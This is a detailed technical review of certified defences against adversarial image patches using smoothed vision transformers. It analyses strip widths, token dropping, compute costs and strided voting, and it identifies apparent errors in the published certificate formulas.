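ViT-S beat ResNet-50 by up to 12 percentage points on single strips, and it kept its lead in the vote. The table shows each network's voting results with 19-pixel strips, as percentages of test images. Patch sizes are given as shares of the image, and the smoothed classifier uses all 224 strips.

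| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| ViT-T | 52.3 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| WRN-101-2 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |

Each transformer did better than its partner in every column. Against 2% patches, the lead was 3.1 points for the smallest pair, 13.3 for the middle pair and 10.2 for the largest. ViT-S also did better than WRN-101-2, which has almost six times as many parameters.

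ResNet-50 certified fewer images than ResNet-18 at all three patch sizes, although it has twice as many parameters and is more accurate on whole images. This suggests that 19-pixel strips, or the training on them, suited ResNet-50 badly. Salman and colleagues put the 13-point lead in the middle pair in their summary, but it is probably the least representative of the three leads.

Transformers also certified more images than convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy. ViT-T and ResNet-50 are less than one point apart in clean accuracy, yet ViT-T certified 22.9% of images against 2% patches and ResNet-50 certified 18.3%. ViT-B reached the required lead of more than 100 votes on 55% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 46% for WRN-101-2 and 36% for ResNet-50, so the correct class tends to win by more votes with a transformer. This difference matters more as patches get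 larger. When patches grew from 1% to 3% of the image, ResNet-50 lost a third of its certified images, while ViT-B lost just over a fifth.

PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, had the best earlier result against 2% patches, with 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy. It uses a network with a small receptive field and masks the most suspicious features before adding up the evidence. ViT-B exceeded PatchGuard by 12 points in certified accuracy and almost 15 in clean accuracy, but took about ten times as long per image. PatchGuard's mask has to be matched to the expected patch size. The version built for 2% patches certifies no images against 3% patches, while the version built for 3% certifies 19.7% of images at all three sizes. A smoothed ViT doesn't have to be built for a particular patch size, because it uses the same votes for every size and only the required lead changes.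 In the published version of their paper, Salman and colleagues list two other defences based on small receptive fields, BagCert and Clipped BagNet, with 22.9% and 7.1% certified accuracy against 2% patches.

They also point out that clean accuracy may suffer when only a small region of a picture reveals its class. Such pictures can also be hard to certify, because the vote limits the influence of every small region, including one that contains the object. A feature k pixels wide appears at least partly in k + 18 of the 19-pixel strips, by the same count that gives Δ for a patch. A certificate against 2% patches requires at least 102 votes. If only the strips that touch the feature vote correctly, the feature must be at least 84 pixels wide, which is more than a third of the picture. Backgrounds often provide further clues, so pictures of smaller objects can still be certified.

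### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues used strips 4 pixels wide in images 32 pixels wide. The pretrained networks expect 224-pixel images, so the researchers enlarged each ablation sevenfold by repeating its pixels. The patch and the strips are still measured in the original pixels, and each image gets 32 votes.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2 × 2 patch | Certified, 4 × 4 patch |
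|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| ViT-T | 85.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ViT-S | 88.4 | 75.0 | 63.8 |
| WRN-101-2 | 88.2 | 73.9 | 62.0 |
| ViT-B | 90.8 | 78.1 | 67.6 |

The transformers again lead in every pair, by 4.3 to 5.6 points against 4 × 4 patches. The leads vary less than on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 is ahead of ResNet-18, as expected from its size.

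A 4 × 4 patch can touch 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 strips, so the winning class must lead by more than 14 of 32 votes, or 44%. For 2% patches on ImageNet the figure is 45%, so the test is about equally strict on both datasets. Accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 because it has ten classes instead of 1,000 and each strip shows an eighth of the picture instead of a twelfth.

Levine and Feizi's defence certified 56.2% of images against 4 × 4 patches, and PatchGuard certified 57.7%. ViT-B is about 10 points above both, but it was helped by pretraining on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues considered pretraining especially necessary because vision transformers need a lot of data and are hard to train on CIFAR-10 alone. Comparing each vision transformer with its paired ResNet is fairer, because the ResNets also started from ImageNet weights.

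### Wider strips at test time

Nobody had tuned the 19-pixel width for ImageNet. It covers nearly the same share of a 224-pixel image as Levine and Feizi's 25-pixel width does of a 299-pixel image. They had compared widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where each test took a lot of computation. The faster transformers made such a comparison practical.

Salman and colleagues varied the strip width only at test time, using the networks trained on 19-pixel strips. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against 2% patches.

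| Base classifier | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 / 18.3 | 54.7 / 19.5 | 57.8 / 19.0 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 / 31.6 | 65.1 / 31.9 | 67.1 / 30.7 |
| WRN-101-2 | 61.4 / 28.1 | 64.2 / 29.1 | 67.2 / 28.8 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 / 38.3 | 71.1 / 38.8 | 73.2 / 38.2 |
| Lead must exceed | 100 | 112 | 136 |

With 37-pixel strips, the clean accuracy of ViT-B rose by almost four points to 73.2%, within three points of an undefended ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The convolutional networks gained more clean accuracy, about six points each. For all four networks, certified accuracy was highest at 25 pixels, but the differences were small.

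Certified accuracy hardly moved because widening the strips had two opposing effects. It made the test much stricter, since a 32-pixel patch can touch 32 + 37 − 1 = 68 strips of this width. If all the other votes go to a single rival, the winner needs 181 of the 224 votes, compared with 163 at the narrower width. But each strip now shows 16.5% of the picture instead of 8.5%, so the base classifier classifies more of them correctly. About as many images gain certificates from the extra correct votes as lose them because the required lead has risen.

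On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Levine and Feizi had lost 13 points of certified accuracy between four-pixel and eleven-pixel strips, and Salman and colleagues also found a steep decline beyond four pixels. They do not explain why ImageNet differs, but part of the reason is probably that its images are larger. Each extra pixel of strip width raises the required lead by two votes on both datasets, which is 6% of the votes on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% on ImageNet. An eleven-pixel strip covers a third of a CIFAR-10 image, and with a 5 × 5 patch the winner then needs a lead of at least 30 out of 32 votes. The equivalent on ImageNet would be a 77-pixel strip, which requires a lead of more than 216 out of 224 against a 32-pixel patch. Certified accuracy would certainly fall at that width too, but the ImageNet test stopped at 37 pixels.

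Wider strips also help less on CIFAR-10. With four-pixel strips, ViT-B certified 74% of its correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against 4 × 4 patches. On ImageNet it certified only 55% of them against 2% patches, so a larger share of correctly classified images lacked the votes for a certificate. Wider strips can give such images the extra votes they need. On CIFAR-10, where most correctly classified images already have certificates, the stricter test that comes with wider strips mainly removes certificates.

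### Wider strips in training

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues varied the strip width in training as well as in certification, using the same width for both. They tested ResNet-50 and ViT-S at widths from 1 to 67 pixels. Width hardly affected ViT-S's certified accuracy against 2% patches, except when the strips were very narrow. Its best result was about 33%, only 1.3 points higher than at 19 pixels. ResNet-50 rose from 18% at 19 pixels to 27% at 37 pixels, its best width.

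This experiment considerably weakens the claim that the change of architecture alone adds 13 points. The difference is about six points when each network uses its best strip width. A well-trained convolutional network with wider strips could have certified almost twice the 14.0% of images that had been the baseline since 2020, and slightly more than PatchGuard.

The transformer's share of the improvement depends on the order of the changes. The new training recipe raises ResNet-50 from the published 14.0% to 18%, wider strips raise it to 27%, and switching to ViT-S brings the result to about 33%. In this order, the transformer contributes six of the 19 points. If the switch to ViT-S comes before the strips are widened from 19 pixels, the transformer contributes 13 points and the wider strips just over one. Narrow strips hurt ResNet-50 badly but ViT-S very little, so the transformer and the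 wider strips largely remove the same weakness.

For ResNet-50, the strip width used in training matters more than the width used in testing. When trained on 19-pixel strips and tested on 37-pixel strips, it certified only 19.0% of images, eight points fewer than after training at 37 pixels. ViT-S lost about two points compared with its best result. A convolutional network may learn to discount the mask's false edges at a fixed distance from each other, and a wider strip moves them further apart. Training on wider strips should also help the early layers. A 37-pixel strip fits the 35-pixel receptive field of ResNet-50's third residual block as well as that of the first, so more of the network's early values can depend on the picture alone. Salman and colleagues did not test either explanation.

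They varied the training width only for this pair. WRN-101-2 might also improve with wider strips in training, which would shrink its 10-point deficit to ViT-B. Longer training may also narrow the gap. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S for 120 epochs and found a gap of about four points at 19 pixels.

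These experiments suggest training a smoothed ViT on narrow strips and certifying with wider ones. Training on narrow strips is faster because fewer tiles contain any part of the picture, and users can later run the same network at several widths without retraining it.

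## Dropping the tokens of masked regions

With strips 19 pixels wide, at least 154 of the 196 tiles in every ablation are completely black. An ordinary convolutional network does as much computation on these tiles as on the visible ones. Salman and colleagues avoided most of this work by removing the black tiles' tokens before the first attention layer. The change requires no new type of layer and does not affect the certificate.

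### The procedure

To obtain one vote, the procedure

1. sets every pixel outside the strip to zero;
2. cuts the ablation into tiles and encodes each tile, with its row and column in the grid, as a token;
3. discards the tokens of tiles that lie entirely outside the strip;
4. passes the remaining tokens and the class token through the attention layers and the classification head;
5. adds one vote for the class with the highest score.

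The prediction is the class with the most votes across all 224 strips, and it still needs a lead of more than 2Δ votes to be certified.

The proof requires that nothing outside a strip can influence that strip's vote. The procedure meets this condition because it first blackens the pixels outside the strip and uses only the strip's position to decide which tokens to keep, so an attacker cannot influence the selection.

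Masking has to come before encoding. If the model encoded the original image and then dropped the tokens outside the strip, the tiles at the strip's edges would still contain pixels from beyond it, and a patch could change a vote without touching the strip. A 32-pixel patch can overlap three columns of tiles, which together are 48 pixels wide, so it could affect 48 + 19 − 1 = 66 votes. The usual count of Δ = 50 would be too low, and some certificates would be false.

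Partly black tiles keep their tokens because they contain visible pixels. The strip can start at 16 different positions relative to the tile grid, and at 12 of them it contains no complete column of tiles. If the procedure dropped every tile with a masked pixel, 168 of the 224 ablations would have only the class token left and would all produce the same vote, whatever the image showed.

Jain and colleagues used that stricter rule in some of their experiments on missingness bias, where the regions they removed did not match the tile grid. They accepted losing slightly more of the picture so that none of the removed region remained. Unlike a 19-pixel strip, their images usually had many whole tiles left.

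Each token's position encoding has to give its tile's place in the original grid. A strip that touches two columns of tiles leaves 28 tokens. If the network numbered these from 1 to 28 after the discard, they would get the position encodings of the top two rows of the grid, which also contain 28 tiles. The network would then process a vertical strip as a horizontal one, with vertical neighbours two places apart in the same row. The encodings would also not show whether the strip came from the left or the right of the picture. Encoding positions before the discard avoids both problems.

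Salman and colleagues describe encoding the whole ablation and then discarding tokens, but their pseudo-code checks the mask first and encodes only the tiles that remain. Both methods give the same result because the encoder handles each tile separately and receives the tile's original row and column.

### The cost of one pass

A transformer layer does two kinds of computation, which grow at different rates with the number of tokens n. Let d be the length of each token's vector, which is 768 in ViT-B. The usual unit of computation is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition.

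The attention step compares every token with every other token. Computing the scores takes n²d multiply-adds, and forming the weighted sums takes another n²d. The fully connected parts handle each token separately. Four d × d matrices produce the inputs and the output of the attention step, and a further block expands each vector to length 4d and shrinks it again, which takes 8d² multiply-adds. The total for one layer is

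12nd² + 2n²d.

Halving the number of tokens, n, halves the linear term and cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. The two terms are equal when n = 6d, which is 4,608 tokens for ViT-B. An intact 224-pixel image has only 197 tokens, including the class token, so the linear term dominates.

Salman and colleagues give a simpler version of the same reason, that d is larger than the number of tiles. This is not quite true of ViT-T, whose vectors have length 192, but its linear term still dominates because the two terms would be equal only at 1,152 tokens.

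The ViT-B figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated from this formula, not measured. ViT-B has 12 layers and uses 16-pixel tiles. An ordinary pass takes about 17.4 billion multiply-adds, of which attention accounts for 4%.

A 19-pixel strip touches two columns of tiles at 14 of the 16 offsets and three columns at the other two. Each column has 14 tiles, so 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens remain. Salman and colleagues estimate the number of remaining tokens as hb/p², where h is the height of the image. For these sizes the estimate is only about 17, because it divides the strip's area by the area of a tile, while even a partly visible tile needs a complete token. The estimate is adequate for their purpose of describing how computation grows with the strip width, but it would overstate the reduction in computation.

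With the class token added, a pass over 28 tile tokens takes about 2.5 billion multiply-adds and a pass over 42 takes about 3.7 billion. The shorter pass needs about a seventh of the computation of an ordinary one. The attention term falls by a factor of 46, but it was only a small part of the total, so the total shrinks only slightly more than the token count.

### The cost of the whole vote

Of the 224 strips, 196 touch two columns of tiles and 28 touch three. Processing them all takes about 589 billion multiply-adds, as much as 33.8 ordinary passes. If every strip touched only two columns, the total would be 31.8 passes. Encoding all the tiles before discarding any, rather than encoding only those kept, would add about 1.3 passes.

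The measured slowdown is close to this. ViT-B took 31.5 seconds to process all the ablations of 1,024 images, 33.2 times the 0.95 seconds it took for one ordinary pass over the same number of images.

The same calculation shows how compute depends on the strip width b. On average, a strip touches (b + p − 1)/p columns of tiles. The term p − 1 arises because strips can be misaligned with the tiles. It does not shrink with the strip, so even a strip one pixel wide needs 14 tokens. The table compares the calculated compute for ViT-B with the measurements by Salman and colleagues, both in units of ordinary passes.

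| Strip width b | hb/p² | Tile columns touched | Average tile tokens | Calculated cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 17 | 2 or 3 | 29.8 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| 25 | 22 | 2 or 3 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 33.2 |
| 37 | 32 | 3 or 4 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 61.8 |

The measured time for ViT-B is the same at 19 and 25 pixels, then almost doubles at 37. ViT-S takes 14.0 seconds at 19 pixels and 20.6 seconds at both 25 and 37. Most likely, the researchers timed a single strip position for each width and multiplied the result by 224. For ViT-B, two columns at every position would take 31.8 passes and four would take 62.9, close to the measured values. The times for ViT-S fit two columns at the narrowest width and three at the others.

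If this explanation is right, the published time for ViT-B with 19-pixel strips is about 6% too low, which is unimportant, but the error is larger for wider strips. ViT-B's average time over all positions would be about 39 seconds at 25 pixels instead of the published 31.5, and about 48 seconds at 37 pixels instead of 58.7.

On CIFAR-10 the vote takes much less computation, since there are only 32 strips. Each strip is 28 pixels wide after enlargement and touches two or three columns of tiles. By the same arithmetic, all 32 votes take about as much computation as six ordinary passes with ViT-B.

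### Measured times

Salman and colleagues timed the networks on an A100 data-centre graphics processor and averaged over 50 trials. They left out the time to load the data and move it to the processor. The table gives the times for 1,024 ImageNet images with 19-pixel strips. The smoothed classifiers use all 224 strips, and using fewer would reduce the time in proportion.

| Network | Ordinary pass (seconds) | Smoothed classifier (seconds) | Ratio |
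|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 39.8 | – |
| ViT-T | – | 6.8 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 149.5 | 223 |
| ViT-S | 0.40 | 14.0 | 35 |
| WRN-101-2 | 3.1 | 694.5 | 224 |
| ViT-B | 0.95 | 31.5 | 33 |

The smoothed transformers were 5.9, 10.7 and 22 times as fast as the residual networks they were paired with, from the smallest pair to the largest. ViT-B was slightly faster than ResNet-18, although it has about seven times as many parameters. The residual networks' times do not change with the strip width.

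### How much of the gain comes from dropping tokens

Token dropping accounts for a factor of 6.8 in the 22-fold speedup over WRN-101-2. Without it, ViT-B would need 224 ordinary passes, taking about 213 seconds instead of 31.5. The remaining factor of 3.3 arises because WRN-101-2 is slower than ViT-B even on ordinary images.

For ViT-S and ResNet-50, the 10.7-fold gain is the product of a factor of 6.4 from dropping tokens and 1.7 from the faster ordinary pass. In the smallest pair, dropping probably accounts for the whole gain, since the formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain for ViT-T and the measured advantage over ResNet-18 is only 5.9. So the advantage rises with size mainly because the larger residual networks are slow, while token dropping contributes about the same factor at each size.

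The part of the speedup that comes from the ordinary pass also depends on the hardware. Jain and colleagues timed batches of 128 images on a 1080 Ti, an older consumer card. ViT-S took 0.041 seconds and ResNet-50 took 0.039, a difference well within the variation between runs. If dropping tokens saves as much on such a card as on the A100, the smoothed ViT-S would probably be about six times as fast there as the smoothed ResNet-50, rather than eleven.

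A fairer comparison would also let the convolutional network skip the black area. A column ablation keeps a rectangular strip, so the network can process the cropped strip alone. Xiang and colleagues did this in 2020 with ResNet-50, and their smoothed classifier took about 33 times as long as an ordinary pass, the same ratio as for ViT-B with dropped tokens. If that ratio held on the A100, the smoothed ResNet-50 would need about 22 seconds instead of 149.5, and WRN-101-2 about 102 seconds instead of 694.5. The transformers would still be faster, by factors of roughly 1.6 and 3.2, but they would lose most of their reported advantage. This estimate is rough because Xiang and colleagues used larger images, 25-pixel strips and different hardware.

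Cropping discards the strip's position in the image, requires joining two pieces when the strip wraps around the edge, and works only for rectangles. Token dropping keeps each token's position and works for a visible region of any shape.

### Accuracy with and without the black tokens

Dropping tokens changes the computation, so it could also change the votes. Even a black tile has a token that encodes its black pixels and position, and this token receives some of the attention weight in every layer.

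The black tokens, however, carry no information about the picture. Their content is the same for every image, and the positions of the visible tiles already show which tiles are missing. A network trained on ablations should therefore be able to do as well without them.

Salman and colleagues tested this by measuring how accurately ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B classify single ablations with and without the black tokens. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed across a range of strip widths. They do not present the same comparison for certified accuracy. A small change in the votes could still move a few images above or below the lead required for certification, but it is unlikely to alter the results much.

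Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens reduced missingness bias, but their ViT-S had been trained on whole images. A smoothed ViT has little of that bias left to correct, so the benefit of dropping tokens is speed.

He, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported a related result in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, published a month after the first version of the work on smoothed ViTs. They pretrained transformers by hiding 75% of each image's tiles and having the network reconstruct them. In one version, the main network received a placeholder token for each hidden tile, and in the other it received only the visible tiles. They then froze the main network, a large transformer called ViT-L, and trained a linear classifier on its output. Accuracy was 59.6% with placeholders and 73.5% without.

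He and colleagues attribute this difference to training the network with placeholders, which do not occur in intact images. When they trained the whole network further on intact images, the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points (84.2% against 84.9%). Both this result and the one for smoothed ViTs suggest that superfluous tokens do little harm once the network has been trained on the kind of input it will receive in use.

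### Faster training

Training a base classifier uses one randomly placed strip per image in each epoch, rather than all 224, so an epoch involves as many passes as ordinary training. Dropping tokens reduces the computation in each pass. For ViT-B and 19-pixel strips, the calculated reduction in multiply-adds is almost sevenfold, provided that the backward pass, which computes the weight updates, shrinks as much as the forward pass.

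Salman and colleagues timed complete training steps on batches of 128 ablations. Transformers with dropped tokens were substantially faster than residual networks, even when the transformers used much wider strips. ViT-S can be trained on narrow strips, which make its steps faster still, with little loss in performance. ResNet-50 needs wider strips, but without cropping these don't increase its training time.

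He and colleagues give more exact figures for training with three quarters of the tokens removed. They also encoded every tile with its position before shortening the list, and needed no special operations for sparse data. Training ViT-L for 800 epochs on 128 cores of TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks, took 15.4 hours instead of 42.4, a speedup of 2.8 times, with 3.3 times less computation. The speedup reached 4.1 times for an even larger transformer with a smaller reconstruction network. These figures include the reconstruction network, which processes all the tokens and is not needed for classification. He and colleagues also report that memory use fell greatly, which allows larger batches.

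### Ablations of unequal length

A graphics processor works most efficiently when every input in a batch has the same size. The strips leave either 28 or 42 tile tokens, so a batch may contain lists of different lengths. Jain and colleagues' code pads shorter lists with dummy tokens and prevents the other tokens from attending to them. Padding gives correct results but wastes computation, since the dummy tokens still pass through the fully connected parts. If all the lists for ViT-B had the longer length, the vote would take as much computation as 47 ordinary passes instead of 34.

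The defence can easily avoid padding because the mask does not depend on the image. Every image keeps the same number of tokens at a given strip position, so a program can process a batch of images one position at a time. For a single image, it can sort the 224 strips into two batches by number of tokens.

Newer software can also process lists of different lengths together without padding. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025) describes packing, in which a program joins all the lists into one long sequence and lets each token attend only to tokens from its own image. Widely used attention libraries such as FlashAttention and xFormers support this directly. For a smoothed ViT, each ablation would take the place of an image.

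Abdellatif and Almasri (2026), in *Dispatch-Aware Ragged Attention for Pruned Vision Transformers*, measured how much packing speeds up transformers that drop tokens partway through the network. They ran DeiT-B on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card. The network ran at 0.96 to 1.03 times its normal speed with padding, no matter how many tokens it dropped. When it dropped half of the tokens after the fourth layer, it processed up to 1.88 times as many images per second with packing as with padding.

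Part of that gain may come from a faster attention routine rather than from dropping tokens. Even with all tokens present, the padded version's routine took 2.07 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images, while FlashAttention-2 took 0.11 milliseconds.

They also found a limit to how much time dropping tokens saves in the attention step. In the same batch, FlashAttention-2 took 0.050 milliseconds with 99 tokens per image and 0.051 with 40. Abdellatif and Almasri attribute this minimum to the fixed time needed to start the routine. Their own simpler routine lowered the minimum to 0.024 milliseconds and was faster than FlashAttention-2 up to roughly 3,000 or 4,000 tokens per batch.

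This floor should rarely affect a smoothed ViT, even though each ablation is very short. The 224 ablations of a single image have 6,888 tokens in total, including the class tokens, so even one image makes a batch large enough to keep the processor busy. A program that ran the ablations one at a time would incur the startup overhead 224 times in every layer.

### Faster attention routines

Much recent work on transformer speed concerns the attention step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that matrix multiplication on Nvidia's Blackwell processors has become so fast that attention spends much of its time on exponentials and moving data. FlashAttention-4, for example, is designed for these processors and reduces both.

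Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on it further in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. Their routine handled 13% more data per second in the forward pass for attention in which every token can attend to every other, as in a ViT. Their tests covered sequences of up to 32,768 tokens.

A smoothed ViT can gain little from faster attention routines. With 29 tokens, attention accounts for only 0.6% of ViT-B's multiply-adds. Its share of the running time is probably higher, because that count excludes exponentials and data movement. Even at 5%, a 13% faster routine would shorten the whole vote by about 0.6%. Faster matrix multiplication would help much more, since it speeds up the fully connected parts, and it would also help convolutional networks.

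Changing the attention routine can also affect the certificate slightly, because the proof assumes that the base classifier always gives the same answer to the same ablation. Abdellatif and Almasri found that the class scores from their packed version and the padded one differed by less than 0.004, because the processor added numbers in a different order. The predicted classes were identical in their tests, but a difference of this size could change the vote on an ablation where two classes are almost tied. An approximate routine is acceptable if it is repeatable, so a careful implementation would fix both the routine and the way it forms batches.

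## Using fewer votes: strided columns and square blocks

Dropping tokens reduces the computation needed for each vote. Salman and colleagues also reduced the number of votes by classifying only every s-th column ablation. With a stride of s = 10, a 224-pixel image gets 22 or 23 votes instead of 224, and voting takes about a tenth of the time. Unlike token dropping, this affects the certificate, because a patch touches fewer strips but each strip accounts for a larger share of the vote.

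### The certificate for strided columns

As before, a b-pixel strip touches an m-pixel patch if it starts at one of m + b − 1 consecutive columns. With a stride, strips start only at every s-th column. A run of L consecutive columns contains at most ⌈L/s⌉ such starts, where the brackets mean rounding up, and it contains exactly that many if its first column is one of them. So

Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉.

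The rest of the proof stays the same, and the winning class still needs a lead of more than 2Δ votes. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel strips and s = 10, Δ is 50/10 = 5, so the lead must exceed 10.

The appendix of the 2021 preprint prints a different formula, Δ = ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which leaves out the strip width. This Δ is guaranteed to be large enough only if the strips are no wider than the stride. With 37-pixel strips, a 32-pixel patch and s = 10, the printed formula gives 5, but the patch can touch seven strips. A class with a lead of 12 votes would then be certified, although the patch could switch seven votes and leave that class two votes behind.

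The error may come from a change of notation. Levine and Feizi used s for the strip width and wrote the number of touched strips as m + s − 1, whereas Salman and colleagues used b for the width and s for the stride. Their published version has no formula for strides in the main text and covers the subject in a supplement.

Their results fit the derived formula, so the error seems to be only in the text. The table shows ViT-B's certified accuracy in percent for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, with the derived Δ in parentheses. For s = 1, Δ equals m + b − 1.

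| Strip width b | Patch side m | m + b − 1 | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 | 41 | 43.8 | 40.6 (9) | 36.9 (5) |
| 19 | 32 | 50 | 38.3 | 37.7 (10) | 36.9 (5) |
| 19 | 39 | 57 | 34.3 | 32.0 (12) | 31.4 (6) |
| 25 | 23 | 47 | 44.0 | 41.6 (10) | 40.9 (5) |
| 25 | 32 | 56 | 38.8 | 36.0 (12) | 35.2 (6) |
| 25 | 39 | 63 | 34.8 | 33.0 (13) | 29.8 (7) |
| 37 | 23 | 59 | 43.0 | 41.9 (12) | 41.3 (6) |
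| 37 | 32 | 68 | 38.2 | 36.4 (14) | 36.1 (7) |
| 37 | 39 | 75 | 34.1 | 33.5 (15) | 30.8 (8) |

The votes do not depend on the patch size, so two patch sizes with the same Δ must have the same certified accuracy. For 19-pixel strips and s = 10, the derived formula gives Δ = 5, 5 and 6 for the three patch sizes, and the accuracies are 36.9%, 36.9% and 31.4%. The printed formula gives 4, 5 and 5, which would make the last two accuracies equal instead of the first two. All six networks show the same pattern.

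The results for s = 5 support the same conclusion. Each additional strip that a patch can touch reduces ViT-B's certified accuracy by about three points, whatever the strip width. For 19-pixel strips, the derived Δ rises by one between the first two patch sizes and by two between the last two, and accuracy falls by 2.9 and then 5.7 points. If the printed formula were correct, the larger fall would come first.

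### Why a larger stride can certify more images

Salman and colleagues report that certified accuracy can fall or rise as the stride increases. They do not explain this, but it follows from the rounding in Δ. An image of width w has about w/s strided votes, so the required lead is 2sΔ/w as a share of all votes. The product sΔ is m + b − 1 rounded up to a multiple of s. A stride therefore makes the test stricter only by the amount this rounding adds.

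With 19-pixel strips and a 1% patch, m + b − 1 is 41. A stride of 10 rounds this up to 50, which raises the required lead from about 37% to 45% of the votes, and ViT-B's certified accuracy falls from 43.8% to 36.9%. With a 2% patch, the sum is already 50, so the required share stays at 45% and certified accuracy falls by only 1.4 points, to 36.9%. For the 2% patch, strides of 8, 9, 10 and 12 round the sum to 56, 54, 50 and 60, so of these strides, the test is easiest to pass at s = 10.

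Part of the remaining 1.4-point loss probably comes from the small number of votes. The lead must exceed 2Δ by at least one whole vote, and one vote is 0.4% of 224 but more than 4% of 22 or 23.

Rounding also changes which strip width is best. Against 1% patches with s = 1, ViT-B certified slightly fewer images with 37-pixel strips than with 19-pixel strips. With s = 10, it certified 4.4 points more with the wider strips, because their sum of 59 rounds up only to 60. Against 2% patches with s = 10, the 19-pixel strips were best. A stride of 10 suits the standard width and the 2% patch unusually well, so a user who expects another patch size should choose the strip width b and the stride s together.

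### Strips that wrap around the edge

The derivation assumes evenly spaced starts, but 224 is not divisible by 10. The preprint says that the classifier uses every s-th ablation but doesn't list the starting columns. The following counts are calculations from the definition, not published results.

An image 224 pixels wide has columns 0 to 223. If 19-pixel strips start at columns 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, and wrap around the right edge, the last start is only four columns from the first. A 32-pixel patch covering columns 0 to 31 touches the strips that start at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and also the two that wrap around from 210 and 220. That makes six strips, but the formula gives five. A class with a lead of 11 votes would be certified, even though the patch could switch six votes and leave it one behind.

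The formula holds if successive starts are at least s columns apart, including the step from the last start back to the first. Leaving out the strip at 220 satisfies this condition, because the step from 210 to 0 is then 14 columns. A stride that divides the image width always satisfies it. For example, s = 8 gives 28 evenly spaced strips. With 25-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, the sum of 56 is also divisible by 8, so no rounding is needed.

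If the published results do use all 23 starts, any error is limited. With 19-pixel strips, a 1% patch can still affect at most five votes, but the lead needed against 2% patches would have to exceed 12 votes instead of 10. The result for 3% patches already requires a lead of more than 12, so ViT-B's true certified accuracy against 2% patches would be at least 31.4%, compared with the published 36.9%.

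### Accuracy and time with strides

Clean accuracy hardly depends on the stride. With 19-pixel strips, a stride of 10 reduced it by 1.0 to 1.7 points across the six networks, and a stride of 5 by at most half a point. The losses were smaller with 37-pixel strips. Neighbouring strips overlap so much that most votes repeat information. Even at a stride of 10, two neighbouring 19-pixel strips share nine columns.

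The table gives the effect for the largest pair of networks. Certified accuracy is for 2% patches, and the times are for 1,024 images.

| Base classifier | b | s | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-101-2 | 19 | 1 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| WRN-101-2 | 19 | 10 | 59.7 | 25.8 | 69.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 1 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 5 | 69.0 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
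| ViT-B | 19 | 10 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 10 | 72.6 | 36.1 | 5.9 |

The strided times are exactly one fifth or one tenth of the full times, so Salman and colleagues probably calculated them rather than measured them. A vote over 23 strips would take about 3% longer than the calculated time. Strides speed up convolutional networks by the same factor, so the transformers' relative speed advantage doesn't change.

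At s = 10, ViT-B with 19-pixel strips takes about as long as PatchGuard (3.05 seconds for the same number of images) but certifies about 11 percentage points more of the images against 2% patches.

### Square blocks

A block ablation keeps a square of b × b pixels and masks everything else. The square can start at any pixel and wraps around both edges, so a 224 × 224 image has 224² = 50,176 block ablations. A block touches the patch only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. There are m + b − 1 suitable starts in each direction, which gives

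Δ = (m + b − 1)².

With a stride of s in both directions, Δ becomes ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉². The preprint's formula for blocks again has s where b should be.

Levine and Feizi tried blocks on small images. On ImageNet, the number of votes makes the method extremely slow, even with token dropping. Salman and colleagues measured a 4.85-fold speedup from dropping tokens for ViT-S with 75-pixel blocks. At that speed, computing all 50,176 votes for each of 1,024 images would take about 69 minutes, compared with 0.67 seconds for one ordinary pass of ResNet-50.

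Strides help more with blocks than with columns, because they reduce the number of votes in both directions. Salman and colleagues state that with s = 10 the smoothed ViT-S is only 2.8 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50. This appears to be a mistake, because their timings give 2.8 only for about 22 blocks, the number in a single row, whereas a stride of 10 in both directions leaves about 500. The vote would then take about 41 seconds, as long as 62 ResNet-50 passes. That is still feasible for research, but slower than ViT-S with all 224 columns, which takes 14 seconds.

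They trained the transformers on 75-pixel blocks and tested blocks of 55 to 115 pixels with strides of 7, 10 and 14. Even with the best block size and stride, ViT-B's certified accuracy was up to five percentage points lower than with columns. They then tested 75-pixel blocks at every stride from 1 to 20, and even a stride of 1, which uses all 50,176 votes, did not improve on columns.

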